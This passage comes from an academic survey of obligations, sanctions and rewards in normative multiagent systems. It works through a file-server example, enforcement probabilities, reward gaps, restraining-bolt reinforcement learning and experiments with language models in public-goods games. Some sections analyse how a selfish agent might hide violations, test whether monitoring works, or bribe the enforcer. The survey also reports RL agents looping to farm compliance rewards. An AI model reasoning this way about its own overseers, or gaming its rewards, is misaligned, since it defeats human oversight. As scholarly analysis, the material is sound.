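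In BOID, obligations are inputs to the agent, which has no enforcer to predict. Boella and van der Torre instead treat obligations as things n wants. What they call a respectful agent tries to fulfil n's goals, so it would stay under 1 GB even if n's counter were broken. Only a selfish agent needs recursive modelling to decide whether to obey.

### The file server with numbers

A ranking cannot express that n will *probably* notice an overrun. For that, a needs numbers. Let storing too much be worth 10 to a, let exclusion cost it 30, and let p be the chance that n catches and excludes it. Obeying gives a 0. Disobeying gives it, on average:

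10 − 30p

A breach has a negative expected payoff when p, the chance of the sanction, is more than one third, so a selfish member complies only above that level. In general, the chance of the sanction has to exceed the gain from the breach divided by the loss from the sanction.

The calculation assumes that a keeps the benefit even if n excludes it, perhaps because a needed the space only for a weekend. If n also deletes the files early enough that a gets no use from them, a gains the 10 only when it escapes exclusion. Its average gain becomes 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p, and the threshold falls to one quarter.

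p is the chance that n detects the overrun multiplied by the chance that it then excludes a. A server that detects half of all overruns must exclude more than two thirds of the offenders it catches. If it detects only three in ten, excluding every offender it catches is not enough, and the sanction must make a lose more than 33.

Repeated checks help n. Suppose each Monday check has a one in five chance of leading to a's exclusion. That chance is too low to deter a from overrunning for a single week. But if a needs the space for three Mondays to get its 10, the chance that at least one check leads to its exclusion is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is high enough to make a comply.

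### When exclusion costs the issuer something

So far p has been fixed, but it depends on whether n chooses to exclude a, which may also leave n worse off. Suppose that n has noticed the overrun. Excluding a would free disk space worth 6 to n, but n would lose the files that a shares with other members. If those files are worth more than 6 to n, it does better to overlook the breach than to exclude a, and a can predict this. The threat is then no longer credible, so p falls to zero and a stores its backup, although exclusion would still leave it 30 worse off. Making exclusion ten times worse for a would not help, because a does not expect it to happen.

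The member a may be unsure how much its shared files matter to n. If a thinks their value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, there is a 30% chance that it is below 6. This is less than a third, so a disobeys even if n notices every overrun. If the range is only 0 to 12, the chance is one half, and a obeys if n notices more than two thirds of overruns.

The server has more reason to enforce when other members are watching. Suppose the shared files are worth 8, and ten other members would each take space worth 1 if a went unpunished. Excluding a then saves n 16 and loses it 8, so the threat is credible again. The server could also automate the exclusion in advance, so that it has no decision to reconsider later.

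*Analyzing Control Trust in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Hulstijn, Tan and van der Torre, 2005) applies the same reasoning to a letter of credit, an arrangement in international trade by which a customer's bank guarantees to pay the supplier once the supplier presents documents showing that the goods have shipped. A carrier can profit by issuing false documents, and the sanction for doing so is a lawsuit. If the carrier expects legal costs to deter the bank from suing, it will form the goal of cheating.

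Hulstijn and colleagues conclude that an obligation works only if the bearer ranks avoiding the sanction above the benefit of the violation and believes that n ranks detecting and punishing violations above leaving them alone. Their version of the definition treats n's reluctance to punish as a goal instead of a desire, so the bearer has to know how n ranks its goals.

### Ways to break the rule

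*Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems* (Boella and Van der Torre, 2004) classifies the reasons for obeying or disobeying by how complex an agent must be to have them. The simplest agent has only motivations. The next also has abilities, the one after that also has beliefs, and the last can take sensing actions to observe its environment before deciding.

On motivations alone, agent a might obey because it wants a tidy folder anyway, fears exclusion, or is a social agent. It might disobey because it values compliance much less than the backup, or because another obligation has a heavier sanction. For example, a's owner might require complete backups and shut a down for failing to make them.

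Whether the threat of exclusion works depends on what a and n are each able to do. If other members keep adding files to a folder that a cannot edit, a may be unable to stay within the limit. It will then be excluded whatever it decides, so the threat gives it no reason to store 1.2 GB rather than 3 GB. a can also make exclusion impossible by opening a second account under another name, because n can then close the first without ending a's access.

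When the agents have beliefs, a can hide the breach. It might put the surplus in a friend's folder, so that n sees nothing wrong in step 3 of the procedure. This works only if n cannot infer what it has not seen. A server that believes sudden growth in one folder is a sign of hidden files may still find the culprit.

A bribe or threat affects step 4 by changing what n would leave unmet if it enforced its rule. Suppose a hosts the community's archive and arranges for it to go offline whenever a's account closes. If n ranks keeping the archive above excluding violators, it will overlook the overrun. A bribe could be extra disk space that n can use as long as it records no violation. In Boella and van der Torre's model, a decides once and n then responds, so a cannot wait for n's response before carrying out a threat or paying a bribe. It has to set up the consequence in advance, and n has to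 believe that it will follow. If a gives n the disk space outright, n has no reason to overlook the violation.

Sensing actions can defeat a deterrent that would otherwise be strong enough. Suppose there is an even chance that n's counter is working, and that n excludes everyone it catches. Since one half is above the one-third threshold, a obeys. But if a can find out whether the counter is working without losing any utility, it can disobey only when the counter is broken, gaining 10 half the time and never risking exclusion. A server that relies on occasional checks therefore has good reason to keep their timing secret.

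Other members can use this reasoning too. Boella and van der Torre propose it as a way to tell when an agent needs to revise its trust in another. Members who rely on a to leave room on the disk should trust it less once they learn that the counter is broken, even though a has not changed. Hulstijn and colleagues call this kind of trust, which depends on an institution's controls, *control trust*, as opposed to *party trust*, which depends on what one knows about the other party.

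### Violators who want an audience

All these violators would like to escape the sanction. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish four kinds of intentional violation, and some of them do not fit this pattern:

- In *direct disobedience*, the violator hopes to go unnoticed or thinks the sanction worth paying. An example is a driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time.
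- In a *norm exception*, the violator has a justification and expects the authorities to waive the sanction. The taxi might be speeding because its passenger is in a medical emergency.
- In *civil disobedience*, the violator acts publicly and accepts the sanction in order to change the rule. Activists post images of breastfeeding on a platform that bans them, for example.
- In *trolling*, the sanction is the point. The owner of a car that always speeds wants everyone to know that fines do not matter to the rich.

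Under clause 6, the troll has no obligation, just as the thief who would welcome prison has none. The activists do have an obligation if they dislike the ban but accept it for the publicity.

Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an agent might choose between obeying and protesting. The agent compares the options in pairs and gives each reason two weights, one for how strongly it supports an option and one for how strongly it counts against the alternative. An option is acceptable if the total weight in its favour is at least as great as the total weight against it. In the activists' case, protest has a weight of 8 in its favour and 3 against it, while obeying has 4 in its favour and 5 against it. Only protest is acceptable, so the agent protests.

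Using two weights lets a reason make protest acceptable without ruling out obedience. But the example's result depends heavily on its illustrative numbers. If avoiding a ban counted for 3 in favour of obeying instead of 2, obeying would tie at 5 to 5 and become acceptable too. Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the method on working agents and offer no procedure for finding the weights.

### Planning around deadlines

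The procedures above treat compliance as a single choice, but a working program also has to schedule it alongside other tasks. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) designed the language N-2APL for this purpose in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*. Each obligation has a deadline and a sanction, and the agent adopts the obligation as a goal whose priority depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction. The programmer specifies how long each plan takes. Some plans, such as reviewing a paper, may need the agent's full attention, so it can carry out only one of these at a time.

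The agent makes a schedule by going through its plans from highest to lowest priority. It keeps a plan if that plan and all those already kept can still meet their deadlines, and if the plan does not break a higher-priority prohibition.

Suppose it is 14:00 and a has to delete its surplus files by 18:00, which takes two hours. It also wants to finish a report by 17:00, which takes three hours. Both tasks need its full attention, so together they take five hours, but only four remain. If avoiding exclusion has the higher priority, a deletes the files and drops the report. If the report has the higher priority, a misses the 18:00 deadline and suffers the sanction. If the deletion took only one hour, a could do both and would comply whichever had the higher priority. The issuer could therefore improve compliance by allowing more time, without changing the sanction.

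Alechina and colleagues prove theorems about this method and report no experiments. Finding the best schedule is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works in every case. They therefore accept a weaker standard, in which the agent leaves out a feasible plan only if it clashes with plans or prohibitions that are at least as important. N-2APL meets this standard in time that grows with the square of the number of plans.

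The weaker standard can give poor results when plans have equal priority. If one plan clashes with each of two others that are compatible, the agent may keep only the first, although it could have completed both of the others. Efficiency also depends on restricting the language. Alechina and colleagues prove, for instance, that if prohibitions could have real-time deadlines, no efficient procedure would meet even the weaker standard, on the usual assumption that P and NP differ.

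An N-2APL agent assumes that it will be sanctioned whenever it misses a deadline, which sets p to 1. It compares sanctions only by rank, so it will accept any number of minor ones to avoid a single one that ranks higher. Once a deadline has passed, the agent drops the plan because it expects the sanction anyway. In the file-server case, a would stop deleting files at 18:00 and leave the rest on the disk. If n still wants the space, it has to impose another obligation with its own sanction.

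### Learning which norms exist

N-2APL agents receive each obligation as a message, but a newcomer to a community may have to infer the rules from what happens to others. Suppose agent a joins a server with no published limit and considers two explanations equally likely. The first is that n excludes 60% of members who are over 1 GB in any month. The second is that there is no limit and 5% of members lose their accounts each month for unrelated reasons.

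Now a sees a member with 1.5 GB lose its account. Such a loss is twelve times as likely if there is a limit, so a's estimate that there is one rises from 50% to about 92%. If a stored more than 1 GB for a month, its own chance of exclusion would be about 56%, well above the threshold of one third, so it stays under 1 GB. It then sees three other members over 1 GB keep their accounts for a month. Its estimate that there is a limit falls to about 47%, and its chance of exclusion to about 31%. This is just below the threshold, so a stores its backup.

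This is enough for a selfish agent, which only needs to know how n will respond. A social agent needs to know whether there is an obligation. Exclusions are weaker evidence of that, since n might be removing large accounts because it can no longer afford to host them. A notice explaining the exclusion would be more informative.

A norm that everyone obeys is particularly hard to learn from sanctions, because there are none to see. A newcomer can look at compliance instead. If most members store between 0.9 and 1 GB, a limit of 1 GB is a good guess. A disk quota would produce the same pattern. The newcomer could tell the difference by trying to upload a larger file, but would risk a sanction if the limit is a norm.

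### The limits of prediction

Recursive modelling takes much more computation as the number of decisions grows. If a and n each have ten yes-or-no decision variables, each has 1,024 possible decisions, and there are about a million combinations to consider. A third agent with ten variables raises this to about a billion. Working out the consequences of each combination takes further computation. Hulstijn and colleagues think that up to three levels of nesting are usually enough, and their letter-of-credit example needs only one. The file server has very few variables, so a could easily check every combination.

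A harder problem arises if n must choose whether to check. Boella and van der Torre give n a fixed list of facts that it can observe, so it never faces this choice. Suppose instead that checking lowers n's utility by 2, that catching and excluding an offender raises it by 8, and that n must decide whether to check without knowing what a has done. If a is going to obey, n should not check. But if n is not going to check, a should disobey, in which case n should check, and then a should obey, so neither agent can settle its decision by predicting the other's.

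Game theory resolves this by letting both sides choose at random. With the earlier values of 10 and 30 for a, the server n checks one time in three, which leaves the member a indifferent between obeying and disobeying. a disobeys one time in four, which leaves n indifferent about checking. If a loses 60 from exclusion instead of 30, n checks only one time in six, but a still disobeys one time in four. Under these assumptions, a harsher sanction lets n check less often but does not reduce violations. Boella and van der Torre's procedure cannot produce this result, because its agents decide in a fixed order and do not choose at random.

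The procedure also depends on a's beliefs about n's desires and goals, which may be wrong. If a thinks that n cares more about keeping members than about enforcing its rule, it will store 1.2 GB, and this is optimal by the formal definition even if n then excludes it. The server can exploit this by appearing stricter than it is, at least until somebody tests it. A cautious member could consider several possible rankings for n and weigh them by how likely they are, but this requires probabilities, which the version without numbers does not provide.

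## Obligations backed by rewards

Instead of threatening to exclude agent a, the server n could pay it to stay within 1 GB. Let r stand for "n gives a this month's bonus", a credit that a can spend on faster downloads. In their paper on norm negotiation, Boella and van der Torre define rewards alongside obligations and sanctions. V is short here for a recognised violation of the norm by a:

- x is obligatory for a if there is a rule ∼x → V.
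- s is a sanction for a if there is a rule V → s.
- r is a reward for a if there is a rule ¬V → r.

When agents propose a new norm, they may attach only sanctions that the bearer wants to avoid and rewards that it wants to have.

These rules describe what happens, not what n wants, so the definition belongs to the automatic level of description, where nobody decides anything.

### How agents negotiate incentives

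In this model, agents create the norms that bind them. They first combine their desires into a shared goal, under conditions that prevent the group from fully favouring one side. They then take turns proposing a norm, which consists of duties for each agent together with sanctions or rewards. Agents may propose a norm only if everyone's compliance would achieve the goal.

In Boella and van der Torre's example, three agents have to share five tasks. Agent 1 proposes that it and agent 2 do one task each and agent 3 do three. Agent 2 accepts, but agent 3 refuses. Agent 2 then offers to do two tasks, which leaves two for agent 3, and the others accept.

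Some norms need no incentive. For example, nobody gains by driving on the left once everybody else drives on the right. But if the group can reach its goal even when a few agents do nothing, each agent may prefer to leave the work to others. The proposed norm then needs a sanction or a reward.

The members of the file server could negotiate a 1 GB limit in this way and back it either by excluding violators or by giving a bonus to those who comply. The model gives them no reason to prefer one to the other, because it treats incentives only as effects of what the agents do. In the model, a bonus therefore takes nothing from anyone, although in a real community somebody has to supply it.

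### Gaps in the reward rule

Suppose the rules are ∼x → V, where a breach leads to a violation, and ¬V → r, where the absence of a violation leads to a bonus. If agent a keeps to the limit, the input is x. The first rule applies only to breaches, so it produces nothing, and without ¬V the second rule produces nothing either. Propositional logic would not let us derive ¬V, because the first rule leaves open whether something other than a breach could also lead to a violation. Under these rules, a therefore gets no bonus for complying.

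This paper's treatment of the sanction has a similar gap, because a desire counts as fulfilled only if what the agent wants follows from its decision, and no rule produces ∼s when a complies. Boella and van der Torre's fuller decision procedure closes the gap by assuming that things stay the same unless a rule changes them, so a member that complies remains a member.

To determine when a reward is due, a designer can either add the rule x → ¬V, by which compliance rules out a violation, or assume ¬V whenever nothing produces V. If n has not measured a's files, it rewards a under the default assumption but not under the added rule, which rewards only members that n has found to be within the limit.

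The reward rule also lacks a context. Suppose the limit applies only to members, making the obligation member ∧ ∼x → V, but the reward rule is still ¬V → r. An outsider that stores 50 GB has not violated the obligation, so under the default assumption n owes it the bonus. Boella and van der Torre's definition of an admissible proposal adds the context Y to the reward rule, Y ∧ ¬V → r, so n owes outsiders no bonus.

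(The same definition prints the obligation as Y ∧ x → V, although the text just before it has ∼x. The slip is harmless, because x there can be any literal, including a negated one.)

Adding the condition Y does not help if agents can easily bring Y about. One person could open 50 accounts, store nothing in them and collect 50 bonuses. A threat of exclusion, unlike a bonus, gives nobody a reason to open an empty account.

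### What the issuer and the bearer want

The reward rule can also be written in terms of the two agents' desires and goals, as in the six-clause definition. The reward version below is a reconstruction, not a published definition, and it changes the sanction version as little as possible.

| Clause | With a sanction | With a reward | Whose attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y → x | Y → x | desire and goal of n |
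| 2 | Y ∧ ∼x → V | Y ∧ ∼x → V | desire and goal of n |
| 3 | ⊤ → ¬V | Y ∧ x → ¬V | desire of n; with a reward, also a goal |
| 4 | Y ∧ V → s | Y ∧ ¬V → r | desire and goal of n |
| 5 | Y → ∼s | Y → ∼r | desire of n |
| 6 | Y → ∼s | Y → r | desire of a |

Clause 5 now expresses n's wish to keep its money. Without this clause, n might not mind giving the bonus to violators as well, and a would gain nothing by complying.

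Clause 3 needs a larger change. A false verdict of violation commits n to an exclusion it would rather avoid when the obligation is backed by a sanction, but saves n the bonus when it is backed by a reward. If clause 3 were still only a desire, n could declare a violation and withhold the bonus while meeting all its goals. The reward version therefore makes recognising compliance a goal of n, which adds the rule x → ¬V that the negotiation paper lacked.

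After a has complied, n has these options:

| Response of n | Desires unfulfilled | Goals unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no violation and pays | not to pay | none |
| Finds no violation but does not pay | to reward compliance | to reward compliance |
| Declares a violation and does not pay | to recognise compliance | to recognise compliance |

An issuer that ranks its goals above its desires will pay the reward, but the six clauses also allow for an issuer that cares most about its money and will not pay.

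A reward puts the issuer n's desires in conflict with its goals whenever the bearer a complies, whereas a sanction does so only after a breach. If the obligation is backed by a reward, n readily recognises a violation because it then owes nothing. Designers therefore have to guard against issuers that invent breaches when they use rewards, and issuers that overlook breaches when they use sanctions.

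### Paying 95 members or excluding five

Suppose the server has 100 members, 95 of whom stay within the limit. If n knows what everyone stores, it has to exclude five members as a sanction or give 95 bonuses as rewards. If all 100 complied, it would have to exclude nobody or give 100 bonuses. As more members comply, n therefore has fewer sanctions to carry out but more rewards to give. Rewards require fewer acts than sanctions only when fewer than half of the members comply.

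The cost also depends on how n treats members it has not checked. Suppose n checks a random half of the members each month and pays the bonus to those it has not checked. If exceeding the limit is worth 10 to a typical member, the bonus has to be slightly more than 20, because a violator has only an even chance of losing it. The five who still exceed the limit presumably value the space more highly.

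| Who gets the bonus | Average number of bonuses | Approximate monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone not found in breach | 97.5 | 1,950 |
| Only members checked and found within the limit | 47.5 | 950 |

Both schemes give a selfish member the same average motive to comply, but the second costs about half as much. However, in a typical month it gives nothing to 47 or 48 obedient members, who may think this unfair.

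To impose sanctions, n needs evidence of a breach, which offenders have reason to hide. If n instead pays only for confirmed compliance, members have reason to open their folders for inspection, although they may move surplus files elsewhere first. While the counter is broken, offenders escape exclusion under a threat of sanctions, but compliant members go unpaid under this kind of bonus.

Rewards can also motivate agents that have nothing to lose. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a game in which a leader may fine members who contribute too little to a shared pool. The fine cannot exceed a member's current balance, so it gives a member with an empty account no reason to contribute, but a bonus still could.

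Once the members have complied, n has the free space it wanted, so it may be tempted not to pay the bonus. Suppose the bonus is 11 per member and each member's compliance is worth 15 a month to n. Withholding the bonus saves n 11 per member once, but if the members then ignore the limit, n loses the net gain of 4 per member in every later month. So n does better to pay if it expects the arrangement to last at least three more months. If everyone knows which month is the last, selfish members will expect no bonus that month and will not comply. That removes n's reason to pay the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month.

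A threat can fail in the same way if n loses something by excluding members, but the failure may take longer to notice. If n stops paying, 95 members miss their bonus within a month, whereas only the five offenders learn at first hand that n has stopped excluding people.

### An obligation or an offer?

Suppose n attaches a bonus to the limit but no sanction. Under Boella and van der Torre's negotiation definition, agent a still has an obligation, because the rule ∼x → V is enough to create one. The sanctions and rewards form a separate control system, which may be empty. The definition also gives a reason to distinguish this obligation from an offer, since exceeding the limit is a violation and turning down an offer is not. Conte and colleagues count rewards, including social praise, among the reasons an agent may accept a norm.

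The opposite answer is that n has only made an offer. A member that exceeds the limit is no worse off than if n had never introduced the bonus. It can give up the credit if it values the extra space more. Boella and Lesmo, who thought norms useless without sanctions, would presumably agree. The first clause, which distinguished a fine from a price, does not distinguish an obligation from an offer, because people who make offers also want something done, as someone who promises a reward for a lost cat wants the cat back.

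A better test is whether the violation does anything besides stopping the bonus. If it does not, n could replace the rules that use V with Y ∧ x → r without changing anyone's behaviour, so the arrangement is best described as an offer. If the violation also goes on a's record, affects whether others trust a, or triggers a duty to delete the excess, then a has an obligation, and the bonus is one reason to fulfil it.

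Even this test depends on what counts as a reward and who pays for it. The formal definition allows r to be ∼s, so "you may keep your membership" would qualify as a reward for complying. Suppose n can observe everyone and funds a bonus of 11 for each of the 95 obedient members by charging all 100 members 10.45 each. Obedient members end up 0.55 better off and violators 10.45 worse off. The result would be the same if n fined the five violators 11 each and shared the money equally among all 100 members, so the bonus scheme is not an offer if members cannot refuse to pay the charge.

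### Training agents with rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) applies this method using a "restraining bolt", named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, which gives the learner extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a logical specification.

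Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that such a bolt works badly for conditional norms, for the same reason that ¬V → r needs a context. Their agent is a merchant that collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. If it must not take wood when it is at a tree, it satisfies this rule at every step it spends away from trees, and the bolt rewards it each time. In their experiments, agents went round in circles to collect more of these rewards.

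They illustrate the problem with a small map. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for unloading it at the market, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Taking the wood would earn it 50 points at once and 100 six steps later, so a reward for compliance has to exceed:

50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103

But the merchant can also stay in an area full of bandits and repeatedly fail to escape, which gives it 15 steps of rewards instead of 10. The reward has to be below 60 for finishing the journey to be more attractive than staying. No reward satisfies both conditions. Rewarding the merchant only when it is at a tree would remove the reason to stay with the bandits, but might give it a reason to linger beside trees.

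Neufeld and colleagues therefore replaced the rewards with penalties for violations, citing Anderson's reduction as their inspiration. They tested the new version on a larger map, training the agent for 5,000 episodes in each case:

| Test | Norms | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary-to-duty | Stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5). If attacked in one, hand over the goods (penalty 120). | It handed over its goods in the area it could not avoid, and went around the next one. |
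| Exception | Do not take wood (penalty 100), unless you have none. | It took wood once. |
| Deadline | Reach the market before sunset (penalty 50). | It took a shorter, less profitable route. |

The contrary-to-duty test works because each norm has its own penalty, much as each norm has its own violation variable in Boella and van der Torre's theory. The system must also reset after a violation so that it can penalise the next one. Without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second dangerous area too, because it would have faced no further penalty, like a member that already expects to be excluded.

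The exception reintroduces a reward. The merchant loses 100 points for taking wood, but receives a reward of 100 points if it had no wood before. In that case it still commits a violation and is refunded the penalty, whereas under Boella and van der Torre's definition of permission there would be no violation.

In these tests, the method produced the intended behaviour on a small map, but the researchers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) adds that the agent needed retraining whenever the norms changed. An earlier method, in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), used a logic for norms with exceptions, but had trouble with conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations.

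In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) calculate the penalties for violating norms. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm finds the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. Neufeld et al. prove that the best policy then minimises violations in order of priority, although violations further in the future count for less.

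In one test, the merchant's most important duty was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but it could not do both. The algorithm set a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important duty needed the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant gains less by neglecting it. With these penalties, the merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and stayed out of the other.

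When the ban on dangerous areas was the only norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. So penalties can also make an agent stall when the only way to avoid a violation is to abandon its task.

For these two norms and a small map, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, instead search for good penalties by training agents with 100 different settings for each set of norms. They also relax the strict ranking of norms, allowing slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly improves compliance with a lesser one. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car that put avoiding collisions above everything else would never leave the garage.

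They tested this version on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects food pellets and can eat ghosts for 200 points each. One norm forbids eating ghosts. Another, with higher priority, requires the player to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. A contrary-to-duty norm requires the player to give up a turn after eating one. With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the averages were:

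| Norms in training | Ghosts eaten per game | Games with no ghost eaten by 100 points | Missed pauses per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 3.39 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | – | – | 89% | 839 |
| All three | 1.10 | 3% | 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

With all three norms, the agent ate little more than the one ghost it was required to eat, and almost always gave up a turn afterwards. Its scores were lower mostly because it ate fewer ghosts. But the results depended heavily on the algorithm. When the ban and the duty to eat a ghost applied without the pause, an agent trained with DQN, another standard algorithm, won 18% of its games, compared with 82% for PPO. Agents that learned from images of the game could follow a single norm but failed to learn the conflicting ones.

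An agent of this kind follows habits shaped by penalties during training, rather than predicting how an issuer will respond. It keeps these habits when nobody is enforcing the norm, which makes it more dependable than a selfish member that has discovered a broken counter. But it will also keep obeying a norm that no longer applies, unless somebody changes its training or, as the 2025 version allows, switches off that norm's influence on its decisions.

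### Rewards and punishments among language models

Language models can also be given the power to reward and punish one another. Experimenters usually test this with a public-goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. Each player does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best if everyone contributes everything. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a version of this game for language models that includes managers and elections.

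Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose between rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions then received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

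The researchers compared the models, all available by early 2025, with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues:

| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
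| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. The experiment cannot show whether rewards or punishments sustain cooperation better, because it did not assign some groups to use rewards and others to use punishments. There is weak evidence against crediting rewards for the models' cooperation, since o1-preview used almost as few punishments per reward as Llama but contributed half as much. The evidence is weak because o1-preview played only one game, while most other models played five. How often models joined the group with sanctions distinguished the successful ones more clearly than their preference for rewards did.

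The payoffs in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game also favoured rewards. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that a reward benefits a group overall only if the recipient gains more than the giver gives up, while a punishment makes both sides poorer. In the game, a reward moves one token from one player to another, so the group loses nothing. Each punishment destroys four tokens, which the group can recover only if later contributions rise.

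The option to punish lowered contributions to a shared pool among six Qwen 2.5 models in Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In one condition, players could spend a token to take three from another player. This option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in experiments with people, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

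At three of the six model sizes, the models punished players who contributed more more heavily than those who contributed less. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishments at low contributors. People sometimes punish generous players in revenge for earlier punishments, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Teo also tried replacing the word "punishment" with "fee" or "deduction", but the wording did not explain the pattern either.

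Teo's players had no counterpart to clauses 2 to 5 of the six-clause definition, which tie the sanction to a breach. Their instructions gave the cost of a punishment and the amount it took away, but not how much anyone ought to contribute, so the players had no common standard for recognising a violation.

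## Accounts of obligation that do not rest on a sanction

The six clauses depend on what the issuer wants and what the bearer wants to avoid, so a threat can satisfy them even if the issuer has no right to make it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised this objection in 1961 against John Austin's older theory that a duty is a command backed by a risk of harm. Hart's example, introduced in *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, is a gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money or be shot.

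In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart distinguishes being obliged from having an obligation. A clerk who handed over money because he believed a gunman would otherwise shoot him *was obliged* to do so, but it would be wrong to say that he *had an obligation* to. Beliefs and motives like the clerk's are therefore not sufficient for an obligation. They are not necessary either, since someone can have an obligation to report for military service while correctly believing that nobody will catch him if he stays at home.

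### The robber and the six clauses

Let n be the robber and a the clerk. Let x stand for "a hands over the money", s for "n shoots a" and V(∼x, a) for n's verdict that a has defied the order.

| Clause | In the robbery |
|---|---|
| 1 | n wants the money and aims to get it |
| 2 | if a refuses, n wants and aims to treat this as defiance |
| 3 | n would like there to be no defiance |
| 4 | if a has defied the order, n wants and aims to shoot |
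| 5 | n would rather not shoot, since the noise would bring the police |
| 6 | a would rather not be shot |

All six clauses hold, and the demand is also public because n has announced it. The clerk therefore has an obligation to pay under the definition.

The formal definition does not distinguish a robber noticing a refusal from an authority recognising a *violation*, because V(∼x, a) is just something that n decides, and a robber can decide it too. Reserving V for breaches of genuine norms would make the definition circular, because it would then use the idea of a norm to explain what an obligation is.

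The definition fits some of Hart's other arguments better. Some theorists define an obligation as the likelihood of punishment for disobedience. Hart replies that there is no contradiction in saying that a man has an obligation but has bribed the police and will certainly escape. The six clauses allow for this because they refer to n's goals, not to n's chances of achieving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) adds that the law does not treat a murder followed by prison as equivalent to no murder. The first clause captures this, since n wants x itself.

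Two of Hart's arguments are harder to answer. The first is that the highest court has a duty to apply the law, although nobody can punish it for failing to. Under the six clauses, the top authority in the file-sharing community, c, has no obligations, because no one has authority over it. The second, which is Hart's main point, is that breaking a rule *justifies* the sanction. Clause 4 makes a's breach n's motive for excluding a, but a motive for an act need not justify it. The clerk's refusal is the robber's motive for shooting, but it does not justify the shooting.

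### Acceptance, delegation and the right to issue norms

Boella and van der Torre could answer that a robber is not a normative agent. In their theory, a normative system exists only because a community collectively attributes beliefs and goals to it, whereas a robber would want the money whatever anyone thought. This excludes the lone robber, but perhaps not a gang that has collected protection money from a street market for years. The traders all describe the gang in terms of what it wants and what it will punish, because this helps them stay out of trouble. The formal model requires only one real agent to describe it this way.

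Raimo Tuomela's notion of acceptance, in *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, is stricter. In standard cases, people must accept something as members of a group and for the group, and be collectively committed to it. Traders who each pay out of private fear have not accepted the gang in this sense. A designer cannot easily check this condition, because a program that joins the file server may accept the server's authority or may just need disk space, and will behave much the same either way.

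Members of a community delegate goals to the normative system, but nobody delegated to the robber the goal of taking the clerk's money. The gang is again harder to exclude, because Boella and van der Torre require only that all *or some* of the agents have delegated the goals, and the gang's members have done that. They also borrow a definition of social order as a pattern of interactions that allows "the satisfaction of the interests of some agent A", and A could be the head of the gang. One could require that the bearer be among those who delegated the goal, but then a community member that never agreed to the 1 GB limit would be free to ignore it.

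A better reply is to add rules about who may issue norms. Hart's theory combines primary rules, which require or forbid actions, with secondary rules about those rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* describes three kinds of secondary rule: a rule of recognition gives the criteria for valid law, a rule of change lets a society alter its rules, and a rule of adjudication settles whether somebody has broken one. Boella and van der Torre could write a rule of recognition as a counts-as rule, by which an announcement from n counts as creating a storage limit for members. No such rule covers the robber. Owens, in *What is the Problem with Authority*, treats the robber's order as a request backed by a threat, and contrasts it with orders that exercise a power to change people's normative situation by declaration.

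But counts-as rules are beliefs of the normative system, and a robber could believe that his own announcements count as law. This reply therefore works only if the rule about issuers belongs to a system that the community accepts, in a fairly strict sense of acceptance. Hart similarly holds that a social rule exists only where people treat it as a standard for their own and others' conduct. Even this may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Hart's conditions can hold where there is no obligation, for example where people regularly urge victims to give their wallets to a mugger.

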